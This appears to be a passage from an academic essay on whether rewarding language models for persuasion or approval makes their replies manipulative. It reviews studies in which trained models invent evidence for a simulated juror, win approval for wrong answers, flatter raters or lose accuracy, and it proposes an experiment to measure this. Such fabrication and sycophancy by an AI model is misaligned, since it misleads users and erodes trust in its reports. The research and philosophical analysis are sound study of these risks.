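In one case from the UK experiments, general training seems to have reduced accuracy more than selecting for persuasion did. Hackenburg and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025. They believe the two are the same size and differ only in their training after pretraining, but OpenAI hasn't described that training in enough detail to show what it rewarded. In a direct comparison, the later version moved opinions 3.50 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

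Dividing the loss of accuracy by the gain in persuasion gives a rough cost per point:

$$\frac{12.53}{3.50} \approx 3.6$$

The reward model for attitude change made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive and 2.22 points less accurate, so its cost was

$$\frac{2.22}{2.32} \approx 1.0$$

General training therefore lost about three and a half times as much accuracy per point of persuasion as training that directly rewarded persuasion. If OpenAI's training reward was not very specific to persuasion, this loss fell, rather than rose, as the reward became more specific.

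That assumption may be wrong, because OpenAI could have used ratings from people who preferred replies that convinced them. The training would then have selected for persuasion to some extent. The later version dates from 27 March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, so the account of that update doesn't explain what changed in this version.

Selection strength is also unknown. OpenAI may have trained the later version on a very large amount of new data, whereas the reward model chose among only 12 replies at each turn. The starting models also differed, and a model that already guesses a lot may lose accuracy faster when training encourages it to make more claims.

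The loss of accuracy and the gain in persuasiveness might also have separate causes, which the ratio doesn't account for. OpenAI could have made the model more willing to answer when unsure and, separately, better at following an argument. Across companies, less accurate models weren't always more persuasive. Grok-3 was about as accurate as much smaller models, but it moved opinions by 9.05 points, less than the 11.76 points for the March version of GPT-4o.

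Ratios like this are also unstable when the change in persuasion is small. For fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, the same calculation gives a *gain* of about 19 points of accuracy per point of persuasion, because persuasion increased by close to zero. The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions is a good reason to doubt that only persuasion rewards reduce accuracy, but the ratios of 3.6 and 1.0 don't measure how harmful each kind of training is.

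### The four methods side by side

The next table shows these results alongside the main findings on each method. When people or simulated people supplied the data for a reward model, the table lists them as the recipients.

| Reward | Study | Model | Recipients | Selection strength | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Wen and colleagues | Llama | Members of the public who voted on replies | Reinforcement learning | Wrong answers that evaluators approved: 46.7% to 70.2% |
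| Approval | Williams and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Simulated users | Repeated training on the best- and worst-rated sixteenths | Harmful replies to exploitable users: increased |
| Engagement (hearts) | Han and colleagues | Meta's chatbot | Real users | Reinforcement learning, weight 0.3 | Safety scores: somewhat worse |
| Engagement (likes) | El and Zou | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated users | Imitating the better of 2 | Unsupported numbers: 1.66% to 4.79% and 7.78% to 5.53% |
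| Attitude change | Hackenburg and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 405B | UK adults | Best of 12 | Inaccurate claims: up 2.22 points |
| Attitude change | Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Simulated juror | 100 steps of reinforcement learning | Invented claims per trial: about 1 to more than 6 |
| Audience-tailored | Han, Liu and You | Qwen2.5-3B | Simulated recipient | Reinforcement learning | Social pressure, as judged by GPT-4o: decreased |

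The rise in invented claims in the courtroom can't be ranked against the other rows, although it looks like the worst result, because the units differ. Six invented claims per trial is a count of how often a model makes things up, and it can't be converted into a measure of how well a model defends its mistakes, such as the 23.5-point rise in approval of wrong answers. The approval result also comes from training in which the model usually couldn't see enough of the passage to find the right answer.

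Studies also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to misbehave. The courtroom prosecutors had short lists of evidence, and the juror couldn't see the lists, so couldn't check their claims. A company's chatbot that earns hearts for friendly messages has less need to invent anything. Even if the prosecutors had been rewarded for approval instead, they might have invented evidence, because a juror who wanted proof would probably have rated them higher for supplying it.

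The recipient can affect how often a model misbehaves. Qwen3-4B invented evidence more often after training against the stubborn juror than against the neutral one, although the reward was equally specific in both cases.

The same model can score differently on the same measure in different experiments. When GPT-4.5 used the information strategy, 56% of its claims were accurate in the second UK experiment and 72% in the third. That 16-point difference is larger than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between rows, but none of these studies varied only the specificity of the reward.

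### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would start with one model and train several copies on different mixtures of two rewards. One reward model would predict how helpful people find a reply, and the other would predict how much it changes their opinion. Both could learn from the same conversations if participants rated the chatbot's replies and stated their opinion before and after each conversation.

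Suppose the researchers scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1, and that the rewards are roughly uncorrelated. If $r_H$ is predicted helpfulness, $r_A$ is predicted attitude change and $w$ is the weight on attitude change, each copy would train on

$$r_w = \frac{(1-w)\,r_H + w\,r_A}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}$$

The denominator keeps selection strength equal across the copies. Without it, an even mixture would have a standard deviation of only 0.71, so the same KL penalty would keep that copy closer to the starting model than the others. The researchers should also check that every copy ends up at about the same KL divergence from the starting model.

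Real people should take part both in collecting the data and in testing the trained models. Each topic should come with a file of evidence, as in the courtroom experiment, so that invented facts are easy to recognise. The file should contain plenty of good arguments, or the models might invent evidence simply because they have run out of true claims. All the copies should have the same instructions, since a prompt that demands persuasion can itself encourage misconduct.

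Human coders would then read the conversations and record tactics such as invented evidence, misleading omissions and threats. They shouldn't know which copy was in a conversation or whether the participant changed her mind, because a coder might judge a tactic more harshly if it worked. Reporting each tactic separately would be better than adding them up, since people will disagree about whether appealing to guilt, for example, counts as misconduct.

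The experiment would be large but feasible. If one copy invents evidence in 10% of conversations and the next in 12%, the researchers would need about 3,800 conversations with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing five copies would take about 19,000 conversations, fewer than the UK study used. The researchers should also repeat the training several times for each mixture, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models.

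They would also need controls. The untrained model would show the baseline level of misconduct, and a copy trained on randomly chosen replies would show whether further training has an effect regardless of what it rewards. Tailoring should be tested separately, by comparing results with and without information about the participant at each weight.

### A slope, a jump or a flat line

If the graded view is right, the results should show a slope, with misconduct rising a little at each increase in the weight on attitude change. This would be useful for developers to know, because even a small persuasion reward would cause some misconduct, and lowering its weight would always reduce misconduct.

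In a jump, misconduct stays low until the weight reaches some level and then rises sharply. Developers could then use a modest persuasion reward fairly safely if they knew where the jump was. A jump could also seem to support the threshold view even if the strength of selection alone produced it.

To see why, suppose that replies with invented evidence score 1 point lower than honest replies on helpfulness and 1 point higher on attitude change, and that the untrained model invents evidence in 10% of replies. Their advantage under the mixed reward is

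$$\Delta = \frac{2w - 1}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2}}$$

The KL-penalty formula implies that training to the optimum multiplies the odds of invented evidence by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table shows the results for weak selection ($\beta = 1$) and stronger selection ($\beta = 0.25$). It also shows the correlation between the mixed reward and predicted attitude change.

| Weight on attitude change | Correlation | Invented evidence, weak selection | Invented evidence, stronger selection |
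|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 17% | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 86% |

The rewards are the same in both columns, but misconduct rises fairly gently with the weight under weak selection and almost jumps between weights of 0.5 and 0.75 under stronger selection. The researchers would therefore need to run the experiment at two or more selection strengths before concluding that they had found a real threshold. The weight at which misconduct starts to increase also depends on how much invention lowers helpfulness ratings. If raters can't detect invention and don't mark it down, any weight above zero will make it more common.

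The meaning of a flat line would depend on its height. If every copy trained on a reward misbehaved about as often as the untrained model, neither reward would be encouraging misconduct, at least at that selection strength. If these copies misbehaved equally often but more than the untrained model, the two rewards would be about equally harmful. Helpfulness ratings might already reward replies for convincing people, so adding a direct measure of attitude change would make little difference. The copy trained on randomly chosen replies would help rule out the possibility that any further training increases misconduct by the same amount.

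## If a message inherits taint from its training, does the taint come in degrees?

That experiment would count bad messages, which can't show whether the taint of a single reply comes in degrees. The answer depends on what makes an influence manipulative. Suppose, contrary to the no-inheritance view, that a message can inherit taint from training.

### Influence that doesn't aim to reveal reasons

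Michael Klenk's indifference view is a natural basis for inherited taint, because it looks at why someone chose a means of influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives a definition in two parts. Someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if:

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

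Roughly, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it hadn't shown the other person any reasons, though he need not be aware of this. Suppose a neighbour tells our user that a land tax encourages building, but only because he has noticed that this argument works. If he would just as readily have told her that all her friends support the tax, then on this view he is manipulating her, even though his argument is good.

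Under this definition, an influencer who cares about the reasons for an action can still be manipulative if he doesn't care about revealing them. A parent may have excellent reasons for wanting a small child to go to bed, but use a trick because the child wouldn't understand an explanation. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible, so on his view a manipulative influence isn't necessarily wrong.

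The view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) also covers influence that nobody intended to be manipulative. One example is a tool that shows visitors two versions of a website and automatically keeps the one that sells more. If the winning version uses a manipulative design, the owner may have acted manipulatively because he didn't care how the design worked, even though he didn't mean to trick anyone.

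Klenk also doubts that anyone could reliably recognise manipulation from wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and we would need to know why the speaker said it to tell which. If Klenk is right, one of two identical messages can be manipulative while the other is not.

### Good arguments chosen for their effect

Klenk names Claudia Mills and Moti Gorin among the philosophers who defended related ideas. In a 1995 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills describes a manipulator who knowingly offers bad reasons "disguised as good". Such a person chooses an argument because it will work, not because it is sound. But the land-tax reply uses respectable arguments, so this description probably wouldn't fit it.

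Gorin's account covers more cases. In 2018 he suggested that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" and needn't bypass or subvert the target's reasoning. In a post for Cardiff University, Klenk discusses Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win the election. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively, because she cares only about whether her tactics work. She is the closest human counterpart to a model that writes good arguments because training rewarded them.

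### Extending the account to training

Mills and Gorin were writing about people. Klenk goes further and suggests that if developers fine-tune a model for effective influence, such as higher sales, its manipulativeness may not depend on anyone's intention. In earlier work on social media, Klenk argued that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate their users. But he doesn't compare training rewards with each other or ask how much taint a single reply inherits. Doing so requires an extension of his account:

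| Klenk's account | Extension to training |
|---|---|
| An influencer aims at a response | The reward measures a response, such as a change of opinion |
| He chooses a method | Training makes some replies more likely, or the system selects a candidate |
| He disregards whether the method reveals reasons | The reward is the same whether or not the reply reveals reasons |

The comparison is imperfect because a person chooses a method for a particular occasion, whereas training changes a model's general behavior. If a model learned to persuade from conversations about facial recognition, the persuasion reward may have had little influence on its reply about land taxes. Best-of-n selection is closer to a human choice because the system selects each reply for its predicted effect. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone.

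### The argument for a threshold

With this extension, a supporter of the threshold view could argue as follows:

1. An influence is manipulative if it aims at a response and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means.
2. That purpose either explains the choice or it doesn't.
3. In training, the reward explains which replies became more likely. The purpose of revealing reasons can therefore explain the choice only if the reward depends on whether replies reveal reasons.
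4. An outcome-only reward for attitude change doesn't depend on this.
5. A reply selected by such a reward is therefore manipulative, even if its arguments are sound.
6. Measuring attitude change more precisely doesn't make the reward any more indifferent to reasons, so greater selection specificity doesn't add taint.

The salesperson in the earlier example praises a car's safety record because head office found that the line sells cars. If head office had tested the line on 10,000 customers instead of 100, it would have measured the line's persuasiveness much more accurately. But the salesperson wouldn't have become more manipulative, because he already didn't care at all whether the line gave the customer a reason. Klenk also accepts a sharp boundary, writing that an action "just is or isn't manipulative", though its wrongness can vary.

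The weakest step is the claim that a purpose either explains a choice or doesn't. In the Cardiff University post, Klenk describes manipulators as "completely indifferent" to how they achieve their goal, but he also says the test is whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role". Many people fall between these descriptions. For example, a campaigner may prefer honest arguments but give them up if they lose her too many votes. She isn't completely indifferent to reasons, but they don't decide what she does, so anyone applying a yes-or-no test has to specify which condition counts.

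Klenk's 2021 article proposes a counterfactual test for manipulation, using notifications from the meditation app Headspace as an example: would the designers have chosen these notifications even if the notifications hadn't revealed any reasons to be mindful? By his definition, a "yes" points to manipulation, although the article says "no", apparently by mistake. The test is useful for training because researchers can calculate what a system would have selected under a different reward.

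### The argument for degrees

A supporter of the graded view can start from the same idea and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on what explains the choice of means.
2. A model's reply usually has several causes, including the text it learned from in pretraining, the example replies it imitated, people's ratings, any reward for persuasion, and the prompt.
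3. These causes can contribute more or less.
4. The more a reply owes to a reward that ignores reasons, the less the purpose of revealing reasons explains it.
5. Manipulativeness therefore comes in degrees.
6. Other things equal, a more specific reward for persuasion contributes more, so taint increases with selection specificity.

This fits how we often judge people with mixed motives. Suppose a doctor recommends a drug partly because it suits the patient and partly because the manufacturer pays her. Most people would think much worse of her if a $5,000 payment had largely decided her recommendation than if a $5 payment had barely influenced it.

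The KL-penalty formula makes the idea of a contribution more exact. Suppose the reward gives weight $w_q$ to a reply's quality $q$ and weight $w_p$ to its predicted attitude change $p$. For any two replies A and B, the optimum satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{w_q (q_A - q_B)}{\beta} + \frac{w_p (p_A - p_B)}{\beta}$$

Let A be the land-tax reply and B a version that also mentions the pensioners. In a made-up example, the model's earlier habits contribute −0.4, quality −0.3 and persuasion +1.0, for a total of +0.3. A would then be about 1.35 times as likely as B. Without the persuasion term, A would be only about half as likely as B.

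A cause can contribute more or less, but that doesn't mean we can give each reply a percentage of taint. Persuasion contributes 1.0 to a total of 0.3 here, so its share would be 333%, which makes no sense. The contributions would also change if we compared the land-tax reply with something other than the version that mentions pensioners.

Some philosophers think manipulation comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen that places influences on a continuum without a clear boundary. On Cohen's account, an influence is more manipulative the more it has features such as exploiting weaknesses, hiding how it works, or aiming to operate a person like a mechanism. But the land-tax reply exploits the same weaknesses whichever model writes it, so many of these features can't distinguish the four copies. Cohen's account doesn't show that selection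 specificity makes a message more manipulative.

### Three harder cases

Suppose a developer uses a reward that is 90% accuracy and 10% persuasion, with both measures scaled to have the same standard deviation. On a simple graded view, every reply would be slightly tainted. On the threshold view, every reply is tainted if any reward for persuasion is enough, but perhaps none is if the reward must ignore reasons completely.

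These answers don't account for the reward affecting some choices more than others. A more persuasive reply beats a more accurate one only if its advantage in persuasion is over nine times its disadvantage in accuracy, so a reply citing an invented study would usually lose. But our user's two possible replies, with and without the pensioners, might be equally accurate. Persuasion alone would then decide between them, and a weight of 1% would give the same result as 10%. We therefore can't infer from the weight on persuasion how much persuasion explains a particular reply.

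In another case, the chatbot has no persuasion training. It writes two drafts, and the system sends the one that a reward model predicts will change the user's mind more. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the chance that the system sends any given reply. A supporter of the graded view could therefore say that the reply has little taint, since its wording comes almost entirely from the model's earlier training.

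A supporter of the threshold view could answer that persuasion fully explains why the user got this draft instead of the other one. Both sides are right, because they are explaining different things. The model's earlier training explains why the user got a reply about empty plots and not, say, a poem. But if the other draft mentioned the pensioners, the choice between the drafts seems more important for manipulation, because that is when the user lost the information. Similarly, an honest speechwriter might give a politician two drafts, and she might use the one that did better in a focus group. The writer's honesty limits how bad the speech can be, but it doesn't explain why she chose that draft.

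The third case is a persuasion reward that penalises bad means, as in the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues. The penalty led the prosecutors to use far fewer misaligned strategies, yet it would have left taint almost unchanged if taint depended only on selection specificity. That is hard to accept, because the reward then depended on how the prosecutor persuaded the juror. A plausible graded view would therefore have to consider limits on means as well as specificity.

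The penalty is also a problem for the threshold view, because the reward depended partly on the means of persuasion but didn't always favor honesty. Inventing a confession would still increase the reward if it raised the juror's probability of conviction by more than the penalty.

A developer could replace the penalty with a ban and discard every speech that contains misconduct, but the remaining speeches might still be selected for something other than revealing reasons. A prosecutor can avoid every forbidden strategy and still leave out a fact that helps the defence. To meet Klenk's standard, the reward would have to favour speeches that show the juror the relevant reasons, which is more demanding than penalising lies.

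### Does approval training already cross the threshold?

If avoiding taint requires a reward that depends on whether a reply reveals reasons, approval training may fail this test too, since it rewards replies just for seeming good. All four copies of the land-tax reply could then be tainted before anyone tries to make a model persuasive. The threshold view would not help us decide whether training for attitude change is worse.

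Klenk considers a similar objection about people. Most sellers don't aim to show buyers their reasons for buying, so his definition classifies a great deal of ordinary business as manipulative. He replies that this isn't necessarily a problem, since not everything manipulative is wrong. In the 2024 article, however, he warns that his view might imply that generative AI is necessarily manipulative. He says this would be unhelpful because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

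One reply is that approval training rewards a model for getting good ratings, while attitude-change training rewards it for changing someone's opinion of the land tax. A message from an approval-trained model might therefore be manipulative as an attempt to win approval, but not as an attempt to win support for the tax. But this reply works only if the rater doesn't give high ratings to whatever convinces her.

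A more common answer is that raters often reward good reasons. The study by Sharma and colleagues gives this some support, since crowd-workers in it preferred truthful replies. Approval training could therefore favour replies partly because they reveal reasons, even though false reasons persuade some raters.

However, the same defence can be made for attitude-change training. In the UK experiments, giving people a lot of information was the most effective strategy, so a reward for changing their opinions may also have favoured good reasons. Gorin's politician could defend herself in the same way, because she uses rational arguments and her voters respond to them. If an audience's preference for good reasons is enough to rule out manipulation, she isn't manipulating anyone, contrary to what Klenk says. Otherwise, the raters' preference for good reasons doesn't clear approval training either.

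The best solution is to ask what the people who designed the reward were trying to measure. If a developer tells annotators to check each claim, look for missing considerations and give high ratings only to well-supported replies, the ratings are an imperfect attempt to measure whether replies reveal reasons, and that purpose helps explain what the model learns. Users who click a thumbs-up button get no such instructions, and neither do people who are asked how far they agree with a land tax.

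This version of the threshold view puts the boundary between careful annotation and thumbs-up ratings, though both are approval training. The boundary could also divide attitude-change training. For example, a developer could reward a change of opinion only if the person could afterwards explain the main arguments on both sides. This makes the threshold view more useful, but the boundary then doesn't follow the order of selection specificity.

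### Can the graded view tell us when a message is manipulative?

The graded view may seem to avoid the question, since it has no natural boundary between manipulative messages and others. A user who asks whether a chatbot manipulated her wants more than a score of 0.4, and regulators need to know which messages a rule covers.

We manage without natural boundaries in many other cases. Music doesn't become loud at an exact volume, but a whisper is quiet, a jet engine is loud, and a city can set a limit in decibels. Cass Sunstein takes a similar view of manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary idea but thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against some forms of manipulation.

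The graded view has no measure of taint equivalent to decibels for noise. The contributions in the KL-penalty formula depend on which alternative reply we choose, and we can rarely calculate them for real systems. The covariance between a reward and persuasive effect isn't a substitute, because it describes replies in general and ignores the means they use. The more serious objection to the graded view is therefore that it lacks a scale on which to draw a boundary. The threshold view has a milder version of this problem, because someone has to decide when a purpose is "decisive".

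### Manipulativeness, probability and seriousness

The idea that taint comes in degrees could mean that one message is more manipulative than another, that it is more likely to be manipulative, or that sending it is a more serious wrong. Someone who thinks a message is either manipulative or not can still accept degrees of probability and seriousness.

Best-of-2 selection shows how probability can vary even if each message is either manipulative or not. Suppose that accuracy and persuasive effect are independent and normally distributed across drafts, and that the reward gives weight $w$ to persuasion and $1-w$ to accuracy. The chance that the system picks a different draft from the one it would have picked for accuracy alone is

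$$P = \frac{1}{180^\circ} \arctan \frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Weight on persuasion | Choices that persuasion changes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |

The last figure is 50% because half the time, the more persuasive of two drafts is also the more accurate. Suppose we call a message tainted only if persuasion changed which draft the user received. Each message is then either tainted or not, but the probability of taint rises smoothly with the weight on persuasion. Even if the threshold view is correct, a user who knows only the weight has good reason to trust systems with a higher weight less.

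This condition is narrower than Klenk's. When the weight is 1, his counterfactual test would presumably count every selected draft as manipulative, even those that were also more accurate, because the system would have chosen them no matter how inaccurate they were. For the same reason, it would count Gorin's politician as manipulative even when her best argument happens to be sound.

Klenk also suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The comparison would probably show that the land-tax reply leaves out the pensioners. A larger difference would be stronger evidence of indifference, but not proof, because a model may also leave something out to keep a reply short.

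How serious manipulation is depends on other things, such as how much is at stake. A salesperson who uses the same tested line to sell a pen and a mortgage is equally indifferent both times, but does something worse when selling the mortgage. Klenk writes in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that the injustice behind manipulated behaviour can be minor or even trivial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, harm to the target plausibly makes manipulation worse, although manipulation can be wrong without harming the target.

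The graded view probably appeals to us partly because we confuse these ideas. A reply from a model trained on attitude change may make us more uneasy than one from a model trained on approval because we think that the reply is more likely to mislead us, or that the developer did something worse. Either could be true even if the reply itself is no more manipulative.

### A ladder from negligence to purpose

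Criminal law in the United States often distinguishes four levels of fault, and these suggest a position between a single threshold and a continuous scale. A negligent person should have noticed a serious risk but didn't. A reckless person noticed it and went ahead anyway. Someone acts knowingly if she is practically certain of the result, and purposely if she wants it.

Applied to training, the levels describe the developer's attitude to manipulation:

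| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Negligence | A developer adds thumbs-up ratings to the reward and never considers that they might encourage flattery |
| Recklessness | She knows about the risk but releases the model without testing for it |
| Knowledge | Her tests show that the model invents evidence in nearly every conversation, and she releases it anyway |
| Purpose | She rewards the model for deceiving or pressuring people |

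This ladder has clearer steps than the graded view and allows more distinctions than a single threshold. It also doesn't treat every attempt to persuade as equally bad. The highest step is for developers whose purpose is to manipulate people rather than to change their minds. A developer who trains a model to argue for vaccination, penalises false claims and checks the results may not be on the ladder at all. A developer who ignores known flattery in an ordinary assistant could be reckless, even though her reward has lower selection specificity.

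Klenk uses the terms less strictly, calling manipulation a kind of negligence in revealing reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he describes Iago's influence on Othello as "reckless and negligent", while accepting that Iago is clever and deliberate. On the legal ladder, Iago would be at the top, because he wants Othello to believe something false. His scheming would be far above a careless website designer's inattention, whereas Klenk's definition puts the two in the same category.

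The ladder is better at grading how seriously a developer has gone wrong than at grading the taint in a message, such as how manipulative the land-tax reply is. Suppose two companies use the same training and get identical models, but only one has read the courtroom study and understands that its reward encourages fabrication. If both models invent evidence, that company is more to blame because of what its developers knew, not because of how the training selected the models' replies.

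## Does the training history matter when the message itself is sound?

A model can write a good reply even if its developer was reckless about what it learned. On the no-inheritance view, that recklessness is a reason to criticize the developer but not the reply.

The land-tax reply is a poor test of this view because it leaves out the pensioners. Suppose instead that it says the tax would be hard on people with small incomes and expensive land, and that the city could let them defer the tax until they sell. This fuller reply is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Suppose also that a model trained on approval and a model trained on attitude change both write it, word for word.

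### The case for judging only the message

Our user gets the same reasons from both models. If she comes to support the tax because it would encourage building on empty plots, that is a good reason whichever model gave it to her. Manipulation is supposed to be something that happens to a person, so it would be odd if she were manipulated in only one case when she reads, understands and concludes the same things in both.

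A definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts as a starting point, shows how little is left for history to change. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if:

1. he brings it about that she adopts it,
2. he does so only by giving her reasons for it,
3. she adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and
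4. he intends all of this.

The first three conditions give the same result for both copies of the fuller reply. The copies could differ only on the fourth, which requires intent, and it isn't clear that either model intends anything. If neither does, neither copy is rational persuasion in this strict sense, but that doesn't make either one manipulation.

McKenna also distinguishes the kind of persuasion someone uses from the rationality of the change of mind that follows. For example, a film can show the horrors of factory farming without stating an argument, and viewers who turn against factory farming because of it may be responding rationally. Our user's change of mind could likewise be rational even if nobody was trying to inform her.

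On the no-inheritance view, a message can still be manipulative even if every statement in it is true. McKenna says that a historian who picks out the facts that flatter a favourite figure is clearly being manipulative. Someone who holds the no-inheritance view can also call the original land-tax reply manipulative, but must then say the same of all four copies.

### Judging by the effect on the reader

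Some accounts of manipulation focus on what an influence does to a person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. His 2025 "Mistake Account" extends this to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. The fuller reply causes none of these mistakes, so neither copy is manipulative on these accounts.

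Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what counts as a mistake. Some go by what the influencer regards as faulty. On this version, a man who offers a sound argument that he wrongly believes to be bad has still tried to manipulate his listener, so the speaker matters even when the message is sound. Others go by what is actually faulty. If a language model doesn't regard anything as faulty, only the second version can be used to judge whether its replies are manipulative.

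Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation without referring to the speaker. On this account, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

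Suppose our user thinks there is a 30% chance that a land tax would increase building, and would settle on 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A reply that moves her to 50% isn't deceptive, but one that moves her to 95% is, because it leaves her 35 points from 60% when she started 30 points away, even though it moves her in the right direction.

Tarsney lets the reader's own considered view set the standard to avoid permitting paternalism. Otherwise, a chatbot could hide a vaccine's side effects to give people the correct belief that the vaccine is generally safe. The definition also doesn't mention training, so two identical replies to the same reader must be judged the same way.

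Berger (2026) objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions like Tarsney's cover simple, less dangerous cases and miss what is distinctive about strategic deception. Under Berger's definition, a system must cause a false belief or prevent a true one, represent the truth correctly itself, and act as it does because it wants and expects this result. Berger uses "wants" and "represents" broadly, for any internal state with the right role in guiding behaviour.

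This definition can distinguish a model that invents a study because it has lost track of its sources from one that invents the same study to mislead. But the fuller reply isn't deceptive under this definition, because it neither causes a false belief about the tax nor hides a true one. The model's inner workings matter only if the reply does one of these things.

### A false belief about the source

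Our user might also assume that the reply contains these arguments because they matter most. That could be roughly true if careful annotators trained the model to give balanced answers, but it would be false if the model was trained only to change attitudes, because it would then have given her different arguments if those had been more persuasive.

So she can have the same thought in both cases and be right in only one. This is hard to ignore on either Noggle's account or Tarsney's, since a reply could be harmless in what it says about land taxes but misleading about why she received it.

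A supporter of the no-inheritance view can fairly answer that the fault lies in failing to label the reply, because a label saying that the developer rewarded the model for changing opinions would correct the reader's false belief about the source without changing the reply. That false belief also does little damage if the reader checks the arguments herself, but it does more if she takes them on trust, because she is then relying on the source as well as the reasons.

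### Training history as evidence

When a user can't check everything, a model's training history gives her evidence about what she can't see. The original land-tax reply, for example, mentions no drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the tax has a serious drawback. If it has none, both models' replies will mention none. If it has one, the approval-trained model leaves it out 20% of the time, and the model trained on attitude change 60%.

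She now searches for drawbacks on her own, with a probability $d$ of finding one if it exists. If $s$ is how often the model leaves out a real drawback, and her search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of a hidden drawback} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times s \times (1 - d)$$

The table turns these odds into probabilities.

| Chance that her search would find a real drawback | Approval training ($s = 0.2$) | Attitude-change training ($s = 0.6$) |
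|---|---|---|
| 0% (no search) | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Before she searches, her doubt about the same words differs quite a lot depending on which model wrote them. As her search gets better, the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 4, and then to zero. The training history also stops mattering if she finds a drawback, because she then knows the reply left it out, whichever model wrote it.

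The calculation assumes that her search works equally well against both models. A model with information about her might learn to leave out the drawbacks she is least likely to discover, which would make it less reassuring if her search found nothing.

Readers can rarely search this thoroughly, especially when a chatbot makes as many claims as GPT-4o did in the UK experiments. Tarsney discusses an easier check, proposed by Evans and colleagues, in which the user asks the chatbot whether she would change her mind if she researched the topic for a day. The answer might mention the pensioners. But Tarsney points out that people who receive advertisements or political messages often can't ask anything, and that a capable system could discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly without saying anything false.

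How much to worry about a persuasion reward is an empirical question. The courtroom experiment gives some reason for suspicion, since the prosecutors invented far more evidence after training. The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions points the other way, because general training may have reduced accuracy more than selecting for attitude change did. It makes sense to check messages from any model, and to check more carefully when the model was rewarded for persuasion.

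A model's record would be better evidence than its training. If our user knew how often this model misled people about taxes, knowing what the training had rewarded would add little. Tarsney proposes "which bot?" laws that would require AI-generated content to identify the exact model that wrote it, partly so that other systems could flag statements from models with a bad record.

Tarsney estimates that directly measuring how much one model misleads people would take thousands of hours of human work. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has collected many of its outputs. Training history is most useful when a model is too new to have a record.

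All of this is consistent with the no-inheritance view. Milk from a dairy with poor hygiene may be good, although a customer has good reason to test it or buy another brand.

### Can a model without intentions manipulate anyone?

An algorithm that keeps whatever sells best, like the website tool in Klenk's example, might end up using tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible answers, including that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does and so the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. Pepp and co-authors take the middle position that technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm instead calls such influence "manipulation-like".

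The looser sense works well for a prosecutor model that invents a confession, since a person who did that on purpose would plainly be manipulating the juror. It helps less with the fuller reply, because whether we would call a person manipulative for sending it depends on why she sent it, and why the model sent it is what we were trying to find out.

People may be able to manipulate others without much of a plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. So a language model's lack of a conscious plan doesn't show that it isn't manipulative. But Joan presumably has hurt feelings that explain her presents, and it is much less clear that a model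 has anything similar.

The developer does have intentions, and she chose the reward. The encyclopedia mentions that an algorithm could be called manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. This puts responsibility on someone who could have acted differently, but it places the fault in a decision she made before the model wrote any replies. A drunk driver has done wrong even if she gets home without hitting anyone. Likewise, a developer who uses an outcome-only reward and checks nothing has done wrong even if our user happens to get a sound reply.

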